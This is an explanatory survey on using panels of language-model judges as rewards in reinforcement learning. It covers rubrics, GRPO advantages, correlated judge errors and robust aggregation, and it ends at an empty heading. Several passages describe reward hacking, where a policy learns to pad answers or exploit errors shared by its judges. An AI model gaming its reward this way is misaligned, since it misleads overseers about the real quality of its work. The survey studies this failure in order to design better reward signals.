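# Panels of Language Models as the Reward in Reinforcement Learning: What the Trained Model Inherits from Its Judges

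## How a panel of language models stands in for a missing reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its answers. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score is called the reward. For a language model, one training step looks roughly like this: the policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch, an outside process scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make the better answers slightly more probable and the worse ones slightly less. The next step starts from the updated policy. A run repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, and the scores are the only information about quality that reaches the policy.

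In mathematics and programming, a short program can often supply the score by comparing the final answer with a known one, or running the code against a set of tests, and returning 1 or 0. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it needs tasks with a clear ground truth (*RubricHub*, 2026). Even in mathematics, the automatic check can be wrong. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, collected 168 cases in which a rule-based checker and OpenAI's model o3 disagreed on whether an answer was equivalent to the correct one. By human judgement, o3 was right in 94% of them. The answers were matrices, piecewise functions and similar expressions, which can be written in many equivalent forms. A rule-based checker is much less likely to fail when the answer is a plain number.

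Medical advice has no answer key. Two good replies to a worried parent may have hardly a sentence in common, and a reply can get every fact right and still leave out the one warning that matters. To judge such replies in HealthBench, a test built on medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, nearly ten for each, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). *Compute as Teacher* (2025) attributes the lack of automatic checkers in domains such as writing to there being too many ways to phrase an equally strong answer for any fixed rule to cover. The real test of a research plan is to carry out the research, which takes too long to do within a training step.

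A developer who wants to train on such prompts needs a substitute for the missing score. A common one is a judge, a language model that reads the prompt and the answer and returns a score or a verdict. A panel is a group of judges with a fixed rule for combining their verdicts into one. The true reward is the score an answer would get if someone knew its real quality. The developer would like to use it, but the policy instead receives the proxy reward, which is the score from the judge or panel. Training raises the proxy reward, but whether the true reward also rises depends largely on which mistakes the judges make.

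### From AI feedback to rubrics

Language models began to supply rewards in 2022, but work from before 2025 is now of historical interest because its judges were far weaker than current ones. The standard method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared pairs of answers, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy trained against the reward model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, replaced some of these people with a language model. The model was shown two answers to a harmful request, along with a written principle from a short list, and picked the better answer. A preference model trained on these picks and on human labels for helpfulness then supplied the reward, so the language model's judgments reached the policy indirectly.

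In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared training on AI feedback with training on human feedback. Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI feedback to those of a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time. For the policy trained on human feedback, the figure was 73%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. The same researchers also tried direct scoring, the forerunner of the panel as reward, in which a language model rates every answer from 1 to 10 during training and there is no separate reward model. One reason for trying this was that a reward model learns from the initial policy's answers and becomes less reliable as the policy's answers change during training. When both methods used a judge of the same small size, raters preferred the summaries from direct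 scoring 60% of the time.

A rating from 1 to 10 doesn't show why a response received it. In late 2024 and through 2025, researchers turned to rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria written for one particular prompt, usually by another language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, prints one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The first criterion is that the answer names exactly five distinct artifacts, which is easy to check, while another is that it conveys a sense of intrigue, which is a matter of taste. So a rubric gives the judge narrower questions, but some still require judgment. *Compute as Teacher* argues that narrower questions still help, because it is easier to decide whether a reply recommends seeing a professional than whether the reply is good.

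Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a training signal. In their basic version a judge answers yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

One rubric scheme gives an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and the avoidance of a common pitfall 0.9. If a medical answer is graded on one criterion of each kind and misses only the important one, its reward is the weight of the criteria it met divided by the total weight, which is 2.2 / 2.9, or about 0.76. Grading mathematics against an answer key is the special case with a single criterion, that the final answer matches the key.

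Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating, which generally worked better than adding up the weights. Policies trained this way scored up to a relative 31% higher on HealthBench than policies trained on a bare rating without a rubric. That figure should be discounted somewhat because the same small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, supplied the reward in training and graded the test. The relative gain was up to 7% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test whose scoring depends little on any judge's opinion.

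### Where a panel can enter, and what it costs

A panel needs a rule for combining its members' judgments. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain average of the judges' scores as its baseline. Averaging reduces the effect of one judge's quirks but doesn't correct mistakes that all the judges share. A panel can also vote on each criterion, requiring either a majority or unanimity for approval. Requiring unanimity lets fewer bad answers through but also rejects more good ones.

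The most direct use of a panel is to score every answer during training. Liu and colleagues do this with two judges at a time, for instance the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 and Google's inexpensive Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. Each judge rates every answer against the rubric, and their combined score is the reward.

A panel can also label data before the policy's training starts. A smaller model, called an imitation judge, learns to reproduce the panel's verdicts and then scores the policy in its place. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built such judges for computer-using agents, which are models that operate a screen, mouse and keyboard. They collected about 320,000 verdicts from strong judges on recorded runs and kept only the runs with nearly unanimous votes, about 85% of the total. They used these to train two judges that cost 30 to 60 times less to run than frontier models, the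 most capable on the market. The larger judge agreed with human labels on 85.6% of runs in a separate test, compared with 89.7% for the best frontier judge. For text, *Codifying the Judge* (2026) describes small reward models trained on 20,000 pairs of answers labelled by GPT-4, or on labels from short programs, which cost about a fiftieth as much.

Finally, a panel can check the policy without rewarding it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies against a single judge and had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check answers to 300 test prompts per subject every 25 training iterations. They treat the panel's opinion as stronger than the single judge's, but explicitly not as the truth. Using different judges for training and evaluation is sensible. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research,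 warns against evaluating a policy with the judge that rewarded it, because the policy may have learned to exploit that judge's errors, and the judge would then count the resulting answers as successes.

These uses require very different numbers of verdicts. The training data of Gunjal and colleagues has about 20,000 prompts, and sampling 16 answers to each produces 320,000 answers in one pass. A panel of three judges that reads each answer once, with the whole rubric in view, would have to return 960,000 verdicts. If the judges scored each of the rubric's 7 to 20 criteria separately, they would have to return between 6.7 and 19.2 million. A periodic check on 300 prompts requires far fewer, but Mahmoud and colleagues still call it expensive.

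The cost of a verdict depends on what the judge must read. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a piece of AI feedback at under one cent as of 2026, against a dollar or more for a human preference label. At one cent each, the 960,000 verdicts would cost 9,600 dollars, and the criterion-by-criterion version up to 192,000. These sums may well be too low for a current frontier panel, because the textbook's example of a frontier model is GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and judges that reason at length before answering use more computation. Sun and colleagues paid between 4 and 10 cents a run to judge 1,019 recorded runs once, for a total of 45 dollars with GPT-5.5 and about 100 with Claude Opus 4.8. They conclude that frontier judges are "out of reach" for the millions of calls in a training run, but they have an academic budget in mind, and their screenshots and long action histories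 cost more to judge than a page of text. At their prices, a million verdicts would cost between 44,000 and 98,000 dollars per judge, which a large developer could probably spend on one experiment but a university group could not.

Judging can also slow training, which often cannot continue until the scores arrive. In the experiments of *SeekJudge* (2026), again with computer-using agents, judging and related overhead added 18.3 seconds to each round. Letting the judge start on finished material while the agents were still working cut this to 7.9 seconds.

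On these figures, a frontier panel is affordable for checking a policy and for labelling a fixed dataset once. Those with enough money could in principle use one to score every answer, but the published experiments mostly use one or two cheaper judges for this. Evidence about frontier panels as the reward itself is therefore mostly indirect.

### How scores become changes in the policy

The studies by Gunjal, Mahmoud and Liu and their colleagues all turn scores into updates with the same algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor needed a second large model to estimate how good an answer one should expect at a given point. GRPO drops that model and compares the answers to one prompt with each other. The policy writes a group of answers (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 for Gunjal and colleagues, 8 for Liu and colleagues), each answer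 receives its reward, and the algorithm computes for each an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Training makes the tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to its size. Two terms in the algorithm limit how much the policy can change in one step and how far it can move from a reference copy of itself.

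Suppose a panel gives four answers mean scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The group mean is 0.6, so the answers differ from it by +0.3, 0, 0 and −0.3. The squared differences sum to 0.18. Dividing by four gives a variance of 0.045, and so a standard deviation of about 0.212. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The policy will move toward the first answer and away from the last, and the middle two have no direct effect. Dividing the sum of squares by the number of answers follows *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Some statistical software divides by one less than that number, which would give 1.22 in place of 1.41. *OR Else* (2026) mentions this choice as one of the things the estimate depends on.

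Now let the panel become more generous and add 0.1 to every score. The mean rises by 0.1 as well, the distances stay as they were, and so do the advantages. The result is quite different if the panel has a weakness for, say, long answers, and one of the two middling answers happens to be long and gains 0.3:

| Answer | Fair score | Advantage | Score with 0.1 added to all | Advantage | Score with B favoured | Advantage |
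|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +1.41 | 1.0 | +1.41 | 0.9 | +0.90 |
| B (long) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.90 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.30 |
| D | 0.3 | −1.41 | 0.4 | −1.41 | 0.3 | −1.51 |

The padded answer now influences the policy as strongly as the best one. The error also affects answers that the panel scored correctly. A loses about a third of its advantage, and the policy is now trained to avoid C, which is exactly as good as B. A panel's general level of strictness matters little under GRPO. Being harsh on every answer about skin disease and mild on every answer about the heart does no harm of this kind either, because the algorithm never compares answers to different prompts. The damage comes from a bias that favours some answers in a group over others, and it lasts when the policy can produce the favoured feature at will, as it can with length.

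Because the scores are divided by their standard deviation, scores of 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58 yield the same four advantages as the original scores, although the panel rated the answers almost equally. If those small gaps are noise, they affect the policy as much as real differences in quality would. When all the answers in a group score the same, their advantages are all zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt in that step. A judge can be right about most individual answers and still be of little use as a reward if it gives them all the same score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures how often two answers in a group tie and how often a whole group ties, as well as the judge's accuracy.

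### False accepts, false rejects and reward hacking

A false accept occurs when a judge approves an answer that is wrong or does not meet the criterion. For example, a teacher might tick "explains the causes and the consequences of the war" on an essay that covers only the causes. A false reject occurs when a judge rejects a correct answer, such as when a teacher crosses out a pupil's 0.5 because the answer sheet has 1/2.

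Judges differ a good deal in how often they err and in which direction. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority vote of their frontier panel on answers to 1,000 medical prompts. Measured against that vote, 4.4% of GPT-5's verdicts on single criteria were false accepts and 3.0% were false rejects. For gpt-4o-mini, the figures were 10.3% and 6.8%. A smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had 37.1% false accepts and only 1.0% false rejects, which means it approved nearly everything. Sun and colleagues compared judges of computer-using agents with human labels and found the same lean toward approval. False accepts outnumbered false rejects by three to one across all judges and by about two to one among the strongest.

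Unlike the 0.1 that every answer gets, this leniency is harmful. When a judge wrongly approves a criterion, it gives credit only to answers that failed it. These false accepts bring the scores of worse answers closer to those of better ones, and they help most the failures that look most like successes. False rejects lower the scores of answers that met a criterion, which takes away part of a good answer's lead.

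Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises the proxy reward without raising the true reward. A call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they close will soon find that its staff cut off difficult callers. Unlike the staff, a policy doesn't need to understand what it is doing. Some of its answers only need to contain, by chance, something the judge wrongly approves. Those answers receive positive advantages, the feature becomes more common in the next batch, and the judge approves it again. An error rate measured on ordinary answers before training can therefore understate the problem, because training moves the policy's answers toward whatever the judge wrongly approves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the typical course, in which the training reward keeps climbing while real quality rises for a time, levels off and then declines.

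Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish this from a failure that can occur even when every verdict is correct. A rubric may list ten things a medical answer should mention but have no criterion that penalizes padding or false statements on other points. A policy can then learn to write long answers that mention all ten and get other things wrong. Replacing the judge with a frontier panel would not change the reward, because the verdicts on the ten criteria were already correct.

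## What averaging several judges can and cannot remove

A judge's score can differ from an answer's true quality for several reasons, and averaging over a panel reduces only some of them. One can write the score as a sum:

score = true quality + shared bias + own bias + noise

The shared bias is the error that all the judges on the panel have in common when they score a given answer, perhaps because they all overrate a confident tone. A judge's own bias is specific to that judge, such as a preference for bullet points. Noise is the part of the score that would change if the same judge read the same answer again. Both biases vary from answer to answer, unlike a judge's general strictness, which GRPO cancels out.

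*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an example of judge bias in code review. A program contained hard-coded passwords for a live system and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive. Asking the same judge again would probably not have helped, because it had identified the error handling and misjudged it. A second judge would help only if it did not make the same mistake.

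Suppose that across many answers the errors of a single judge have a variance of 1, with 0.39 from bias shared by all the judges, 0.41 from the judge's own bias and 0.20 from noise. Averaging nine readings by one judge divides only the noise by nine, which leaves a variance of 0.82. Averaging one reading from each of nine judges also divides the own bias by nine, which leaves 0.46. Adding more judges cannot reduce the variance below the 0.39 from shared bias. Sampling more answers from the policy doesn't remove the shared bias either. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that averaging a training update over more attempts reduces the update's variance but not the error caused by a biased reward.

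### How many independent judges a panel is worth

The general formula needs only the correlation between the judges' errors. Let each of k judges have errors with variance 1, and let any two judges' errors have correlation r. The variance of the sum of their errors is k variances of 1 plus k(k−1) covariances of r. Dividing by k², because the mean is the sum divided by k, gives

variance of the mean error = (1 + (k−1)r) / k

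With independent judges r is 0 and the variance is 1/k. A correlated panel is therefore as good as a smaller number of independent judges, and setting the two variances equal gives that number:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k−1)r)

As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/r and never passes it. The idea is much older than language models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, already showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models. With that value the formula gives:

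| Judges | Variance of the mean error | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 0.46 | 2.18 |
| no limit | 0.39 | 2.56 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found the same pattern in ratings of sentiment and toxicity, where bias fell steadily as panels grew to five members, but going from one judge to two reduced it most. The formula assumes that all judges are equally accurate, but adding a much weaker judge to a plain average can make the average worse.

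### Votes and Condorcet's theorem

Panels that vote on whether an answer is right have a similar limit. The usual argument for voting is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and that voters err independently. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. For example, if each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time on a panel of three and 90% on a panel of nine.

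Judges may not be independent even if they never see each other's verdicts. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) explains that anything that influences several voters at once correlates their votes, including shared evidence and shared ways of thinking. It gives the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera recording. Jurors who study the recording carefully will mostly get the case wrong, and adding more careful jurors won't help. Language model judges share evidence because they all read the same answer, and their overlapping training data gives them similar ways of reading it.

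If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. That falls to about 80% if a fifth of the answers are misleading and each judge is right on only 10% of those and 85% of the rest, even though each judge's overall accuracy is still 70%. This happens even if the judges err independently within each kind of answer, and adding more judges would help very little. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves the general result that, when jurors share the same evidence, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading as the panel grows.

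The panel in this example is also worse than a single judge on the misleading answers. One judge gets 10% of them right, while the majority of nine gets fewer than one in a thousand right. If the mistakes are false accepts, a policy trained against one judge would occasionally lose reward for such an answer, but a policy trained against the panel almost never would.

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that judges err independently and that each is right more than half the time. If we consider misleading and ordinary answers separately, the judges' errors are independent within each kind, but each judge is right less than half the time on the misleading answers, so the second assumption fails. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

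### Picking the best of eight answers

Training needs a panel that can tell better answers from worse ones, and a simple selection problem shows how much averaging helps. A policy writes eight answers whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus a normal error, also with standard deviation 1, and the answer with the highest average score wins.

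The best of eight draws from a standard normal distribution is on average 1.42. The panel's scores have variance 1 + v, where v is the variance of its mean error, so the winning score is on average 1.42 × √(1 + v). Only part of that is quality. By a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give for normal errors, the share is 1 / (1 + v), and the rest is luck with the judges. The expected true quality of the pick is therefore

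1.42 / √(1 + v)

| Who scores the answers | v | True quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.39 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.21 |
| Nine independent judges | 0.11 | 1.35 |
| A judge without error | 0 | 1.42 |

Nine correlated judges recover about 40% of what the single judge loses through its errors, which is still a worthwhile gain, though nine independent judges would recover more than 80%. The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli's judges, which classified the relation between pairs of sentences. Their errors on answers to one prompt could be more or less correlated than that.

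### Why training is harsher than picking

In this example, picking more strictly never hurts. If quality and error are both normal and independent, an answer with a higher score also has a higher expected quality, however high the score. This is not guaranteed for a policy trained against real judges.

The classic demonstration is the study by Gao and colleagues, now mainly of historical interest because it used models from the GPT-3 generation. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the true reward. They called it the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, from which they trained smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve

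gold score = d × (α − β log d)

fitted well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β the later loss, and β was smaller for larger proxy models. A penalty on moving away from the starting policy did not improve the trade-off in their runs. It had about the same effect as stopping early.

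Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy's answers moving outside the range where the proxy was reliable. For example, longer answers may be better among those the proxy learned from, so the proxy rewards length and keeps doing so after extra length has stopped helping. Noise like that in the selection example can't explain the fall.

Picking the best of several answers can cause the same trouble, and did in their experiments when there were enough candidates, but it only chooses among answers the starting policy would write. The KL divergence from that policy is 1.2 for the best of 8 answers and only about 10 for the best of 60,000. In reinforcement learning the changes add up, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning did less damage than picking at equal divergence, but it can move the model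 much further from the starting policy.

An idealised form of training shows what this means for a panel. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a version that multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here β stands for how hard training pushes, and has nothing to do with the β in the curve above. Suppose 1 answer in 100 has some feature that adds nothing to its quality, and every judge overrates it by 2 points. Among eight sampled answers the feature turns up at all only 8% of the time, so it can't spoil more picks than that. If the rest of the score is unrelated to the feature, its share of the trained policy's answers is:

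| Strength of training (β) | All nine judges overrate the feature | One of nine overrates it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 7% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 36% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 80% | 1.9% |

Averaging protects well against a flaw in one judge, cutting the undeserved bonus from 2 points to 0.22, but it doesn't protect against a flaw all the judges share. Even against one judge's flaw the protection is only partial, since at β = 20 the feature that judge overrates would also reach 46%.

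Random mistakes are much less dangerous than consistent ones. In the mathematical model of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a checker that errs at random slows training but does not change where it ends, as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, training takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. Consistent mistakes can also be fairly harmless when the policy has no way to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, cites a run on programming problems whose tests let some wrong answers pass, and wrongly accepted answers did not become more common over 800 steps. The variance of a panel's error therefore doesn't fully predict the harm it will do, because a small shared bias toward something the policy can easily produce may matter more than a lot of noise.

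Two later lines of work bear on panels. Ensembles of reward models reduced the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues had found but did not remove it, partly because their members shared errors, according to the literature review in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026). Aouad and colleagues asked how much the amount of training data for the proxy matters, which is relevant to an imitation judge that learns from a panel's verdicts. In their model the achievable gain grows as

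√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K the KL divergence the developer allows. With few labels, letting the policy move further brings no more true quality, and because of the logarithm each doubling of the labels helps only a little. Their experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, matched the predicted dependence on M closely. But they selected and reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy. The gold model's own errors also count as truth in this design, so it can't show what happens when the panel that supplied the labels was wrong.

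### When one judge fails badly

Besides making errors of ordinary size, judges sometimes fail outright. A judge may refuse to rate an answer to a medical question, or return text from which the scoring program can't extract a number, and some programs then record a zero. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) reports such parsing failures in 0.6% of scores on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, with 33% for the smallest judge on the harder one. If three judges would all give an answer 6 out of 10 but one score is recorded as zero, the mean drops to 4, and the answer ranks below one that all three judges scored at 5.

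Acharya and colleagues assume that judge i gives an unbiased score most of the time, but with probability αᵢ produces a faulty score that can be anything at all. If mᵢ is the average of its faulty scores, the panel's mean is off by

(1/N) × Σ αᵢ (mᵢ − true score)

One badly failing judge can shift the panel's mean score by any amount. A bigger panel divides that judge's error by a larger N, but a proportionally larger error cancels the benefit. In practice, a developer can limit the shift by rejecting any score outside the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, one judge of three can then shift the mean by at most 3.3 points, and one of nine by at most 1.1. Those are still large errors when the answers in a group differ by less than a point.

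*RoPoLL* replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. For a single score, this is the ordinary median. With several scores per answer, it also reduces the influence of a judge whose scores look normal individually but not in combination. If the true scores for two attributes are both 2.5 out of 5, a judge that returns 0 and 5 stays within the scale on both but is far from the other judges, so the geometric median gives it less weight.

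Acharya and colleagues replaced 30% of the judges' scores with random extremes. On a benchmark with human ratings from 0 to 4, a panel of three open-weight judges had a typical error of 1.18 when its scores were combined with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. When no scores were corrupted, the geometric median was at most 6.4% less accurate than the mean. When the added errors were unbiased noise, the mean was slightly better, as theory predicts.

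The corruption in these tests struck individual scores, and a median depends on most of the judges being sound. Three judges and an answer that deserves a 6 are enough to show this:

| Case | Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 5, 6, 7 | 6.0 | 6 |
| One judge far too generous | 5, 6, 10 | 7.0 | 6 |
| Two judges with opposite faults | 0, 6, 10 | 5.3 | 6 |
| Two judges with the same fault | 5, 10, 10 | 8.3 | 10 |

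One faulty judge doesn't affect the median, and neither do two if they err in opposite directions. When two judges share a fault, the median discards the only sound score and does worse than the mean. Taking the lowest score would give 5 in that case, but then a single judge that is too harsh would determine the reward. A robust average can correct for faults in a minority of judges, but not for a bias that most of them share.

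### What the judges' scores can guarantee

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what a developer can conclude about a panel's shared errors, and how much damage those errors can do when someone picks the highest-scoring answer. They first put all judges on a common scale, so that each score is the answer's true quality, plus an offset for that judge on that prompt, plus an error that depends on the answer. Comparing answers to the same prompt cancels the offsets and leaves the errors and their covariances (how strongly they vary together).

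Afrin and Shihab show that disagreement among judges measures only the part of their error that averaging reduces. Checking only the cases where judges disagree can therefore miss errors they share. If each judge's error has variance 1 and the errors of any two judges have correlation r, the expected disagreement among k judges (the average squared distance of the judges from their mean) is (1 − r)(k − 1)/k. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, this is 0.54, and the variance of the mean error is 0.46. If the correlation rises to 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.09 even though the variance of the mean error rises to 0.91.

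No statistic computed from the judges' scores alone can remove a bias that all the judges share. If every judge adds one point for a confident tone, the scores are exactly what they would be if confident answers really were one point better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence about quality, such as an answer key or a human expert. A stronger judge used as a reference can only partly replace that evidence, because its own random errors look just like an error shared by the whole panel. Two reference judges can correct for this if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's, which is hard to ensure with two similar language models.

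The guarantee itself concerns the best of K answers. It assumes that the panel's errors average zero over the answers from which the candidates come, and that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. The picked answer's true quality then falls short of the best available answer by an expected amount of at most

2 × √(2v ln K)

This bound grows slowly with K. Raising the number of answers from eight to eight million would less than triple it. But the bound is loose. In the example with eight answers and nine correlated judges, it allows a loss of 2.76, while the actual loss is 0.24.

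The guarantee also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, provided that the errors on each new answer still average zero and are no more spread out, given the full history of the search. A policy that learns to hack its reward violates this condition, and Afrin and Shihab state that their result does not cover such cases.

Their experiments are small. With five judges and 32 answers per problem from a 360-million-parameter model, the full panel picked correct answers to school mathematics problems 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores picked clearly better answers than the plain mean. They also tried to certify a limit on the panel's error from 80 pairs of answers, but the result was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would require about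 100,000 pairs.

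## How often strong judges make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure how strongly judges' errors are correlated without training a model. Several judges grade the same set of answers, and the researchers then compare each verdict with a human label or an answer key and count how often the judges are wrong on the same items.

### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was language inference, in which a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled every item, and their most common label counted as correct. Kohli drew 1,000 items each from the MNLI and SNLI datasets, which use this task, and 1,000 from AlphaNLI, where the judge decides which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations.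 A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers to a prompt.

The average correlation of 0.39 and the effective number of judges, 2.18, both come from MNLI. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli also simulated a panel whose members kept their individual error patterns on easy, medium and hard items but erred independently.

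| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

More elaborate ways of combining the votes helped little. Kohli weighted judges by their accuracy and also tried a statistical method that infers each judge's error rates from how the judges agree. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual majority and the simulated one. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

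Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, the average correlation rose to 0.46.

The nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Filtering verdicts by panel agreement before training an imitation judge, as OSReward did, therefore keeps the errors that all the judges share.

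These numbers may not apply directly to a current panel, because the judges date from 2024 and 2025 and many of the labels are disputable. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the human labellers had chosen the panel's answer. People also make the same mistakes as each other, though to a lesser degree. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on an MNLI item are worth only 5.8 independent ones, because some items are harder than others. But disputed labels can't fully explain the judges' shared mistakes. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent ones, and RewardBench, which has definite answers, gave the lowest number of the four datasets.

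### Better than the average judge but not the best

These results seem to contradict the original case for panels. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed replacing one large judge with several small ones from different developers. Their panel consisted of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and cost about an eighth to a seventh as much as GPT-4. All of these models are now obsolete. On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders better than GPT-4 did. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

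| Question set | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel's lead over GPT-4 was much larger than its lead over its own best member, and on HotpotQA it scored below that member. GPT-4 was also an unusually weak baseline here. On Natural Questions, prompting it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725.

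A panel can easily beat its average member without beating its best one. Suppose three judges grade 100 answers. Judges B and C are both wrong on the same 15 answers, and each is also wrong on 5 that the other two judges get right. Judge A is wrong on 5 of those 15 and on 5 others that B and C get right. The majority vote corrects every mistake that only one judge makes, so it is wrong only on the 15 shared answers and right on 85. This beats the judges' average of 83.3 but not A's 90, because B and C outvote A on 10 answers that A gets right. Kohli's MNLI panel shows a similar pattern. Its majority vote scored 72.0%, above the average judge's 67.5% but about the same as the best judge's 71.8%.

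A developer may not know which judge is best, and that can change with the task. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on MNLI, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on SNLI and RewardBench. Without labelled answers to compare the judges against, a panel is still a reasonable protection against picking a bad one.

### Newer models and open-ended answers

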